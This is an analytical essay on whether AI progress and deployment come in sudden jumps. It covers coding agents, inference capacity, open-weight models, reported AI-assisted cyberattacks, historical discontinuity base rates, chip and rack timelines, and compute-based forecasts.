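Many programmers described something like this in late 2025. Simon Willison, a software developer, has collected their accounts on his blog under the label "November 2025 inflection". That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and a coding version of it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Paul Ford, a writer and former head of a software company, found the earlier tools useful but halting, whereas the new ones could run for an hour and produce whole websites and apps, though with flaws. Willison's explanation is that the models improved incrementally but passed a threshold, after which they could solve many harder coding problems.

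These are the impressions of a few enthusiasts, but revenue also rose quickly. Anthropic said that its coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year in November 2025, six months after its general release. By mid-February 2026 the rate was over $2.5 billion. Anthropic said that revenue and weekly users had both at least doubled since the start of the year, so the growth did not come only from existing customers paying more. But revenue had already grown from almost nothing to the $1 billion rate in the six months before November, so it is hard to tell whether the trend changed that month.

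Use kept rising after that. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for October, gives annualised revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, though these figures cover all their products. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices for its own models, so cheaper subscriptions or tokens cannot explain that growth. Use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year at that pace, so the pace can't last long.

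Prices, tools and reliability all changed around November 2025. Anthropic charged a third as much per token for Opus 4.5 as for Opus 4.1, which may have contributed to the change programmers described. But it had been selling Sonnet 4.5, which cost even less per token, since September, and programmers did not describe the same change then. Opus 4.5 may still have cost less per task, because it needed far fewer tokens than Sonnet 4.5 to reach the same score on a coding benchmark.

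Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes that the main subscriptions have mostly kept their nominal prices, although companies have added more expensive options, such as OpenAI's $200-a-month plan alongside its $20 one. Ford used a $200 plan to convert a large data set, a job for which he says his company would once have charged $350,000. Even if that figure is a hundred times too high, the work was worth many times the subscription price, so a threefold change in price would not have affected his decision.

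The tools improved more gradually. Claude Code had been available in some form since February 2025 and already summarised its work when its context filled up. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to do this. OpenAI also began keeping some customers' KV caches for up to 24 hours at no extra charge, by moving them from the accelerators' memory to cheaper storage nearby. This freed scarce memory and let OpenAI serve more people, but it didn't let the agents do new kinds of work.

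Better reliability is therefore the most likely main cause. The low price was necessary for such rapid adoption, but it had probably been low enough for some time. Nobody has published a test that would separate the causes cleanly, such as giving similar programmers an old model and a new one in the same tool at the same price.

### Limited capacity

A sudden rise in demand becomes a sudden rise in use only if companies have enough chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) combines chip sales with measurements of how well each chip runs agents. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit calculation grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips improved more at running agents than in calculation speed, partly because racks with fast links let more users share each read of a model's weights.

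Even so, demand may be growing faster than supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens people want, for a given model and price, was growing about tenfold a year. The estimate is rough because it relies on total token counts from Google and other providers, which mix large models with small ones. If demand suddenly rose tenfold when chips were already fully occupied, supply growing 4.6-fold a year would take about 18 months to catch up.

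Agents also use much more capacity per token than ordinary chat. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens all the NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 chips in the world in late 2025 could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters.

| Input per request (tokens) | Output from all the chips (tokens per second) |
| --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

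If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The chips could easily provide that for short requests, but perhaps not for the longest ones. A shift from chat to agents with long contexts can therefore cause a shortage even if the number of tokens stays the same.

Companies respond by rationing use and raising prices. Anthropic has reduced its customers' quotas during busy hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from the largest models to rise, and everyday users to move to smaller models that improve fast enough to replace the largest ones. Stewart reports that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using frontier models, or nearly 2 billion using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

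One kind of use can jump even when capacity is limited. If coding agents used 5% of a company's chips, the company could increase that share tenfold at once by giving them half of its chips. The shortage would then affect its other customers.

### Models that fit on ordinary computers

A person who runs a model at home avoids rationing and pays only for the computer and its electricity. The model has to fit in memory first:

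memory in GB = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

This gives the following sizes:

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| LLaMA 13B (2023) | 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 21 billion | 42 GB | 10.5 GB |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 350 GB | 87.5 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

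Actual files are somewhat larger, and the KV cache and other programs also take up memory. A laptop with 12 GB left for the model can hold about 6 billion parameters at 16 bits or 24 billion at 4 bits. To produce each token from a 13-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, the laptop has to read 6.5 GB. If its memory delivers 100 GB per second, it can produce at most about 15 tokens per second, which is fast enough for conversation.

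Image generation became cheap to run first. In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which could produce an image in seconds on a consumer graphics card using less than 10 GB of memory. The model does most of its computation on a compressed version of the image. A 512 by 512 pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers, while the compressed version contains 16,384, or 48 times fewer.

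Stable Diffusion let many people generate images at home for the first time, but it wasn't a capability jump. OpenAI had shown DALL·E 2 in April, and it had more than 1.5 million active users by the time OpenAI opened it to everyone in September. Running Stable Diffusion at home mattered most to people who wanted to modify the model or avoid a company's rules. Once people had copies of the weights, Stability AI couldn't take them back.

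Language models followed in early 2023. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February, and someone soon leaked them online. In March, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller versions on a MacBook at 4 bits per parameter. In Meta's tests, the 13-billion-parameter version had done better than GPT-3 on most benchmarks. The memory needed for roughly GPT-3's level of performance had therefore fallen from 350 GB to 6.5 GB in less than three years. Using a smaller model, which Meta had trained on more than three times as much text as GPT-3, reduced memory about 13-fold, and storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced it another fourfold.

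In both cases, better training and compression reduced the memory the models needed until they fitted on laptops that people already owned. This had a modest effect on total use, because ChatGPT already offered a better model free online.

### How far open-weight models lag

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. Some of these models are too large for a home computer. Kimi K2.6, the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, is 500 GB and needs a server. Most people who use such models rent them.

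Renting is cheap, however. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross profit and that Kimi's developer sells nearly at cost. If that is right, GPT-5.5 costs only about four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6, and the rest of the price difference is profit.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for June found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. The gap can be larger at a given moment. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored about the same as GPT-5 had in August 2025 and eight points below GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

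Models small enough for a home computer are only slightly further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

As long as open-weight models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, they improve at the same rate, and a jump in closed models should appear in open ones some months later. The jump can be much bigger for someone who can't use closed models, such as a hospital that must keep its records on its own computers or a criminal whose accounts keep getting blocked.

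### The rise in cyberattacks

Cheap open models may have contributed to a deployment jump among attackers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) covers a 24 November report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said AI was making attacks faster and cheaper. It attributed the lower cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with either "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and the agency said their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

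This fits the threshold model. An attack is worthwhile to a criminal if the expected gain exceeds the cost, so lower costs make many smaller targets worth attacking. But the NCSC named several causes and did not estimate how much each contributed. Resold access would make attacks cheaper even if no open models existed. The hacking software may also have been the last thing attackers needed, in which case open models could have been cheap enough for months before September.

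Open models were becoming more capable at the same time. *The Epoch Brief* for November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test, on computers with no internet connection, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 completed a serious hacking task without human help for about $1,000 per success. The task had previously required either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a frontier model. An attacker who started using such a model in the autumn could therefore do something new as well as pay less. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the NCSC published in December, concerns frontier models, so open models are not the only source of new risk.

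The timing of the rise is also uncertain. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published on 3 November, officials were still predicting a rise. Companies were using AI to find many more vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attackers exploiting them. This need not contradict the later report, which concerned attacks on long-known weaknesses. The agency may also have received or recognised reports of the autumn attacks late.

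Epoch AI's polls of the US public found no detectable change between June and September in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But the polls ended just as the rise reported by the NCSC began, and the NCSC was describing attacks on organisations.

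## Why have large jumps been rare, and does the reason hold for AI hardware?

Mythos Preview was months ahead of earlier trends, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Jumps of ten years or more are uncommon in other technologies too. One explanation is that people spend money to get past an obstacle early when they can see a large reward behind it. AI hardware may be an exception, because a company can't buy the next generation of chips before it exists.

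### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, such as bridge spans, ship sizes and particle accelerators. It found 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, but many were in trends too short or uneven to judge clearly. Ten events produced a clear jump of at least 100 years. They included the first large Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop Atlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one clear jump of that size.

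That percentage is probably much too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that it or others suspected had jumps. AI Impacts treats the figure as a rough upper limit. Even in these trends, the average chance of a large, clear jump in any given year was about 0.1%.

The type of measure made a big difference. The table includes the less certain jumps.

| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps of a century or more |
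| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other measures | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Features may jump more often because a builder can improve one of them by sacrificing others. In 1918 Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air; the previous record was around one mile. The shells were small, the gun could hit only city-sized targets, and its barrel wore out quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted one. But features are also easier to measure, so AI Impacts may just have found more of their jumps.

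The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample. In *All of NunoSempere's Comments + Replies*, he describes taking 50 technologies, which he considered random enough, from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. He judged each one mostly from its Wikipedia article and found big discontinuities in 12, or 24%. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four of the 50, or 8%.

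AI Impacts' 32% is the share of promising candidates that had a large, clear jump. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would have looked promising, so it makes sense to multiply the two, as he in effect did. A researcher from the AI Impacts study found this reasonable but worried that some of Sempere's technologies were too broad. Aviation, for example, contains so many inventions that at least one was likely to produce a jump, so the chance for any single measure should be lower. Sempere then split his list into broad and narrow technologies and found big discontinuities in 24% of each. This is weak evidence that breadth doesn't matter, because one group had only five discontinuities and the other seven.

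They also disagreed about what counts. Sempere's 12 include petroleum, whose use may well have risen suddenly. That would be a deployment jump, but it wouldn't show that people's ability to heat their homes or travel also jumped. He also included the transistor, but the type found in modern chips was at first slower and less reliable than the one it later replaced. Computing was getting cheaper at almost the same rate before and after that type was invented in 1959, according to figures from the economist William Nordhaus.

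On a measure that doubles every year, a ten-year jump is a thousandfold gain, and a hundred-year jump is a gain of about 10^30. The low base rates for jumps this large are a good reason to doubt predictions of an overnight transformation, but they give little information about the jumps of one or two years that memory or faster links might cause in AI.

### Paying to cross a threshold

AI Impacts offers an economic reason to expect smooth progress. Suppose a gun is a hundred times as useful if its bullets travel slightly faster than 500 metres per second, and bullets from existing guns reach only 100. A manufacturer could charge almost a hundred times the usual price for the faster gun, so it would be willing to build one as soon as the cost fell to almost a hundred times that of an ordinary gun. The first buyers would get a much better gun but gain little overall, because they would pay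 so much for it.

The table adds invented numbers. An ordinary gun costs 1 and is worth 1. A fast gun is worth 100, and the cost of making one halves every year. The last column assumes that the fast gun also needs a part nobody can make until year 7.

| Year | Cost of a fast gun | Best value for money, if money is enough | Best value for money, with a missing part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
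| 4 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 8 | 8 |

If money is enough, value for money starts to improve after year 4 but never jumps. If a necessary part is also missing until year 7, value for money rises eightfold that year, because three years of falling costs take effect at once.

Even when the argument works, it applies only to value for money, so the speed of the best gun still jumps in year 4. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern. For about a thousand years, explosives had ranged from roughly half to twice the power of TNT for the same weight. An early atomic bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which AI Impacts puts around 7,000 years ahead of the trend. But the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. An AI model could likewise jump in capability but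 cost so much to run that few people use it.

AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. A direct test would be to check whether jumps are rarer in trends that people work harder to improve, which Grace lists as an open question.

AI Impacts similarly argues that if more AI hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would presumably be using a great deal of it already. A jump would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly, and AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect that. NVIDIA's move from eight closely linked chips to 72 may be an example of such a sudden opportunity.

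### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. The plan relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI abilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data.

The assumption is that abilities rise smoothly relative to inputs such as research effort, not necessarily over time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, abilities might shoot up within months, but the assumption could still hold because research effort would have shot up too. It also allows for some surprises, provided they are infrequent, affect only narrow abilities, and do not take a model from complete failure at a task to reliable success.

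Their main argument is that AI now attracts billions of dollars a year and thousands of researchers, who divide the work into many smaller problems. Sometimes a system works well only once several of these problems are solved, so a breakthrough on one has a limited effect while the others remain. In other cases, improvements can substitute for one another, and overall progress is the sum of many contributions. If one of 100 equal contributions turns out ten times as large as expected, the total is only 9% higher. Researchers also tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which leaves fewer big ones to find.

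Shah and colleagues cite reasonably good evidence that large jumps in AI are rare on broad measures. In one study, researchers predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within a percentage point from models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. In another, predictions for two broad benchmarks were off by up to 20 points when computing power rose tenfold, so progress was only roughly predictable. Progress on individual tasks was less regular, but most of the sudden improvements that researchers had reported were still under 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to over 90% correct, and their two examples involved increases of about tenfold or more in training compute.

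More recent data also show changes of pace rather than jumps. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. These accelerations fit approximate continuity fairly well, although a large enough one would violate it if computing power, research effort and data had not grown to match.

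Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing argument against their view. Their example is step-by-step reasoning, which helps only models above a certain size. They reply that average performance with step-by-step reasoning improves smoothly as models grow, and that the threshold is merely the size at which it overtakes answering directly. Other technologies also have thresholds, but jumps in them are still rare, so Shah and colleagues expect crossing one to have little effect.

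The reply works well for this example, because a model near the crossover can use either method, and choosing the wrong one makes little difference. It is weaker when the alternative is much worse, as it was for planes that couldn't yet cross the Atlantic. The comparison with other technologies also relies on base rates that are a poor guide to jumps of a year or two.

For hardware, whether progress counts as a jump depends most on which inputs it is measured against. Shah and colleagues list computing power as an input, but not memory or the speed of links between chips. If a new rack let a company run a much better model without any extra computing power, capability would jump relative to the inputs on their list, though it might still rise smoothly relative to memory.

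### What softens a step in hardware

Developers can often get around a shortage by spending more, as the gun manufacturers did. DeepSeek spread a model over 320 chips when one server was too small, and developers of AI agents use summaries when the context window is too short. Before the new racks arrived, any company willing to accept slower answers and a higher cost per token could have served a larger model from a chain of H100 servers.

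Competition between chip suppliers also spreads the change over time. Google and Amazon had chips with larger scale-up domains than NVIDIA's eight-chip servers before NVIDIA's racks were widely available, so AI companies gained access to large domains at different times. Because the record for the best model moves only when a company overtakes the leader, part of a company's jump may only bring it level with the leader. Mythos Preview, for example, was further ahead of Anthropic's trend than of the trend for all developers.

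Some customers also benefit less than others from a new machine. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, a 72-chip rack is sometimes worse value than eight-chip servers for models that don't need to spread over many chips. When the users are AI agents, the software that coordinates requests can become the bottleneck before the links between chips do. Companies with such workloads have little reason to switch at once. Those that do switch must wait for suppliers to build and install the racks, so their customers get the benefit gradually.

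### What makes a step large

Some measures of hardware do jump. The standard NVIDIA machine had 640 GB of fast memory in 2023, 1.1 TB in 2024 and 14 TB in 2025. If we take the growth from 2023 to 2024 as the trend, the 2025 rack was nearly four years ahead of it, though two machines are very little to base a trend on. The jump came from linking more chips together. Memory per chip grew without a jump, from 80 GB to 141 GB and then to about 190 GB.

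Steps this large do not come with every generation. SemiAnalysis describes Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as having links that are twice as fast but still connect 72 chips.

Chip designers also have to decide what to build before they know what models will need. NVIDIA had a design that linked 256 of its older Hopper chips, but customers ended up with servers of eight, possibly because the models of 2022 and 2023 did not reason at length, which is the use that gains most from linking many chips. By the time reasoning models made larger machines valuable, companies had filled their data centres with small ones. Few people had foreseen this change, so earlier investment could not make it gradual.

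NVIDIA has also made the opposite mistake and built a feature that customers did not want. It advertised several generations of its chips as twice as fast on models in which half the numbers were zero in a fixed pattern. According to SemiAnalysis, forcing models into this pattern made them less accurate, so programmers largely ignored the feature. NVIDIA later changed its designs and left the feature out of its announcement of Rubin. Customers' choices corrected the mistake, but only after several generations of chips.

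The argument from many parallel efforts is weaker when a few companies lead the field. According to nostalgebraist, the speed-up in the best AI scores in 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI. Even with thousands of researchers working on AI, if one company is well ahead, a delay or breakthrough there directly affects the best scores.

A delay at one company can also cause progress to build up. gw attributes the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 to such an overhang, and points out that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If Brockman is right, the backlog formed despite strong competition and huge budgets. But the broad index of abilities showed no matching jump, which resembles the pattern in AI Impacts' study.

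### How large could a hardware jump be?

A hardware limit can cause a large jump only if it holds back a lot of progress before it is lifted. NVIDIA's standard machine went from eight chips to 72 in about two years. Even if the eight-chip servers had held back all AI progress during that time, and the 72-chip racks had then delivered it all at once, the jump would have been about two years of progress. But training methods and data kept improving, and much of that progress reached users through models that fit on the smaller servers. The effect on the best available model is therefore probably well under two years of progress.

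A jump as large as the one made by the first non-stop Atlantic flight is unlikely, because existing AI systems are improving much faster than ships were. Someone who had been limited to a weak model on one computer could see a jump of more than two years' progress, but it would not change the overall record.

Smoothing should be strong wherever developers can use money to make up for a missing resource. They can buy more machines to serve more users, buy extra memory, or pay engineers to work around the shortage. Smoothing should also be strong for total use and for the best score across all developers, because different users and companies cross the threshold at different times.

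Smoothing is weaker when a task needs one long sequence of steps. Buying more of the old eight-chip servers would not speed up each reinforcement learning attempt, but a company's first few racks would. The most plausible jump caused by hardware is therefore a sudden improvement in one company's best model, after the company trains a larger model that was previously too slow for reinforcement learning. Mythos Preview could have been such a case, but the evidence doesn't show that it was.

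The next steps may have less effect. The 72-chip racks are already about large enough for the models best suited to training systems built from them, so going from 72 linked chips to 144 should help less than going from eight to 72 did. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a leading model in 2031 will use only about 11 times the pretraining compute of one in 2028, and that the improvement between them will be perhaps two thirds of the improvement from 2026 to 2028.

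## Could forecasters see such a jump coming, and how early?

Grace thinks a forecaster could plausibly have predicted the jump from planes to intercontinental missiles. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and a missile's range depends on its speed.

A short calculation shows how much a forecaster could have known. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile on its longest possible flight moves forward at:

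forward speed = √(range × g ÷ 2)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. Crossing the narrowest part of the Atlantic, about 2,600 km, requires a speed of about 3,600 metres per second, or 7,000 knots. Germany's V-2 rocket had a range of about 320 km in 1944, which gives about 2,400 knots, already eight times as fast as the 1945 airliner whose crossing record the missile later broke. A forecaster at the end of the war could therefore have known that the first missile to cross the ocean would beat the record more than twentyfold. The date was much less certain, because it depended on how soon rockets would fly eight times as far, which they did not do until 1957.

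Forecasters had less warning of other jumps. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold, and physicists thought the leading theory ruled them out above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 researchers found one that worked at about that limit, and a year later another that worked above 90 kelvin. The smaller surprise was a year's warning of the larger one, and such surprises may be useful signs in general. By Grace's quick count, 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change came with a jump.

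There is little systematic evidence on how often people saw jumps coming. AI Impacts' spreadsheet of 88 jumps has columns for evidence that anyone expected them and for how many years ahead major governments expected them, but these appear to be blank. Another column, which is filled in, records whether AI Impacts' researchers, or whoever suggested the trend, expected to find a jump. They did for nuclear weapons and the printing press, but not for the Paris Gun. This column shows how AI Impacts chose its trends, but doesn't show how much warning people had.

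### How long new machines take to arrive

Forecasters can usually see new AI hardware coming well in advance. The maker announces a new machine, a few customers receive the first ones, and factories and builders then need a year or more to deliver most of them. The table gives approximate dates for three systems, using Nesov's estimates for bulk construction.

| System | Announced | First systems | Bulk of construction |
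| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | March 2024 | Around the end of 2024 | 2026 |
| Google Ironwood | April 2025 | Late 2025 | 2026 |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra, large domain | March 2025 | Planned for 2027 | Late 2028 or 2029 |

Nesov attributes the last stage to the limited capacity of factories and construction crews. They can't make everything at once, so the first fifth of the machines is ready well before the rest.

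The last column matters most for a deployment jump, because a company needs many machines to serve all its customers. A capability jump could come sooner, since a developer can use the first machines for reinforcement learning. If Ironwood made Claude Mythos Preview possible, which the evidence doesn't establish, outsiders had about 12 months' warning from Google's announcement of the chip. But they didn't learn that Anthropic would get a very large number of Google's chips until October 2025, less than six months before Anthropic announced the model.

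Schedules can also slip. NVIDIA planned to put Rubin Ultra chips in a new rack called Kyber, which links 144 chips, but in July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would not arrive until 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). A Chinese news report (龙, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*) gives the details. The rack depends on a 78-layer circuit board that replaces more than 20,000 cables, and manufacturers were struggling to make it. NVIDIA had also designed a stopgap, two 72-chip racks placed back to back, but cancelled it because cloud companies disliked the odd design and the extra maintenance. SemiAnalysis also reported that NVIDIA had dropped the larger version of the Rubin Ultra chip, leaving one with about half the performance.

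*PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) reports that NVIDIA denied the delay and said its plans had not changed. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan said the problem was unlikely to affect NVIDIA's chip roadmap. The suppliers and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because NVIDIA can sell the new chips in its existing type of rack, as SemiAnalysis expects.

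Nesov's forecasts give a rough idea of how much a delay would matter. He expects the best model for 2028's training compute to have about 240 trillion parameters, 7.9 trillion of them active. He estimates that 72-chip racks with ordinary Rubin chips would limit a model to 83 trillion. A developer limited to those racks could keep the same number of active parameters but have only about 10 total parameters for each active one, instead of 30. He estimates that going from 8 to 30 helps about as much as doubling training compute, so the developer would lose slightly less than a doubling, which takes about six months at his forecast growth of almost fourfold a year. The loss may be smaller still, because he expects a shortage of training text by then, which makes extra inactive parameters less useful.

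### Scoring a forecast from 2025

At the end of 2025, Nesov predicted which companies could offer larger models to all their users, based on the machines each would have. He thought the largest main models at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, probably had several trillion parameters.

| Prediction | What happened | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google and Anthropic might have main models about ten times larger by the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 | A larger model probably came early, but perhaps not ten times larger |
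| OpenAI would probably keep the smaller GPT-5 as its main model until mid to late 2026, though a larger one might appear earlier with a high price or usage limits | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, at three times GPT-5's price per output token | Roughly right if GPT-5.5 is larger |
| OpenAI would catch up during 2026, then fall behind in model size again until late 2028 or 2029 | OpenAI does not publish model sizes | Cannot be checked yet |
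| NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra would arrive in 2027, with enough machines for main models in late 2028 or 2029 | SemiAnalysis reported a delay, and NVIDIA denied it | Too early to say |

He also thought xAI might be able to offer a 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 at a reasonable price from early 2026, because xAI had fewer users to serve. That forecast depended on xAI finishing the model in time, so it doesn't test his hardware argument well.

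Nesov's later figures cast doubt on the tenfold increase. He has since used 3 × 10^26 operations as Fable 5's training compute. By his rule for the best model size, that suggests about 650 billion active parameters and 5 trillion in total, whereas he had forecast "tens of trillions". But the compute figure is a guess, and Google or Anthropic may have released something larger later in the year.

The forecast did not help much to predict ability. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI roughly matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, and bigger machines did not give Google's released models a lead.

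The forecast gave several months' notice that Anthropic might soon offer a larger model. It would have been easier to score if it had covered things outsiders can observe, such as the price per token of a company's largest model, how fast the model runs, and whether ordinary subscribers can use it without tight limits. These would not reveal the model's size, but they would show whether the company could afford to serve it widely.

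### Changes that give no notice

Better software can shift a resource threshold without new hardware. The smaller LLaMA models, for example, were running on laptops within weeks of their release. DeepSeek-V4's smaller KV cache helped with long contexts about as much as a tenfold increase in cache memory would have, and anyone could use it as soon as DeepSeek published the weights.

Forecasters can sometimes see a jump coming from research papers. Google researchers published grouped-query attention in 2023, the year before Meta released Llama 3, which uses it. But companies now keep many of their methods secret, as Anthropic did with those behind Mythos Preview. Even when a method is public, outsiders may not know whether it will work at a larger scale until someone tries it.

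Developers also use their models before releasing them. If a new model speeds up a company's own research, the effects begin while the public still sees only the old one. A forecaster who counts from release dates will then overestimate the warning time, and the effects may even begin before there is any warning. Outside evaluators who work within the company could learn of the change sooner, but this would help forecasters only if the evaluators were allowed to share what they learned.

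### What forecasts based on compute leave out

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a well-known compute-based model of AI progress in 2023. It tracks effective compute, the amount of calculation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Davidson guessed that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He expected effective compute to grow by more than fivefold a year in that period, and possibly a hundredfold:

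years from 20% to 100% = ln 10,000 ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Davidson estimated that going from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them would take about 10,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 5.7 years. If it grows a hundredfold a year, it takes two. Davidson put about a 25% chance on the transition taking less than a year, and thought this could happen without any discontinuity, so rapid change doesn't require a resource threshold.

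His framework has no separate limit for the memory or fast links needed to run a finished model. A simple way to add one is to assume that developers never train a model too large to serve:

usable training compute = the smaller of (compute available, compute suited to the largest model that fits)

The table applies this to Nesov's estimates. For 2023 and 2024, it uses his cap of 1.3 trillion parameters for H100 servers. By his rule, that is the best model size for 1.9 × 10^25 operations.

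| Year of model | Compute available | Growth | Usable with a memory limit | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | | 1.9 × 10^25 | |
| 2024 | 2 × 10^26 | 9.5-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | None |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^26 | 3-fold | 6 × 10^26 | 32-fold |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.2-fold | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.2-fold |

AI kept improving in 2024, whereas a strict memory limit would have turned fairly steady growth into a year of standstill followed by a leap. Developers could train smaller models on more text, improve them with reinforcement learning, or accept a higher running cost. In a realistic forecasting model, AI systems that exceed the memory limit would therefore be slower and more expensive instead of impossible, and the leap would be more gradual.

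Forecasts of when AI will be widely used must also account for cost. Davidson separates what AI can do from its effects on the economy, and expects slow deployment to delay those effects. As a rough rule, wide use for a single task begins at the latest of three dates: when the model exists, when there are enough machines to serve it, and when its price falls below the value of the task. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, has enough machines by December, and at first charges $500 for a task worth $20. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the price reaches $20 after about 15 months, and wide use begins then. If the task were worth $200, the price would be low enough after about four months, but wide use would have to wait until December for the machines.

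Nesov argued that estimates of effective compute can also greatly exaggerate progress. They multiply together several years of gains from better training methods, but some of those gains apply only to models of a certain size, or only to the tests that matter at the time. Others in the same discussion replied that many improvements, including the Transformer design, keep working as models grow. If Nesov is right, a forecast of effective compute could be wrong even when memory is plentiful.

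### Testing with more resources than users have

Someone who wants early warning of a resource threshold needs to watch more than training compute.

| What to track | What a sharp change could lead to |
| --- | --- |
| Memory and bandwidth of one scale-up domain | Larger models become practical to run and to train with reinforcement learning |
| Number of such machines each company has | A larger model reaches all of a company's customers |
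| Price and speed at a fixed level of ability | Many more tasks become worth doing with AI |
| Errors per step on long tasks | Agents start to finish tasks that they used to fail |
| Scores with far larger budgets than usual | Ordinary users get the same results once prices fall |

The last of these gives the most direct warning. A tester who spends ten times as much per task as ordinary users do can see what those users will be able to afford once prices have fallen tenfold. The warning time is:

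years of warning = ln(tester's budget ÷ usual budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

| Tester's budget compared with the usual one | Warning if prices fall 5-fold a year | Warning if prices fall 13-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 17 months | 11 months |
| 100 times | 34 months | 22 months |
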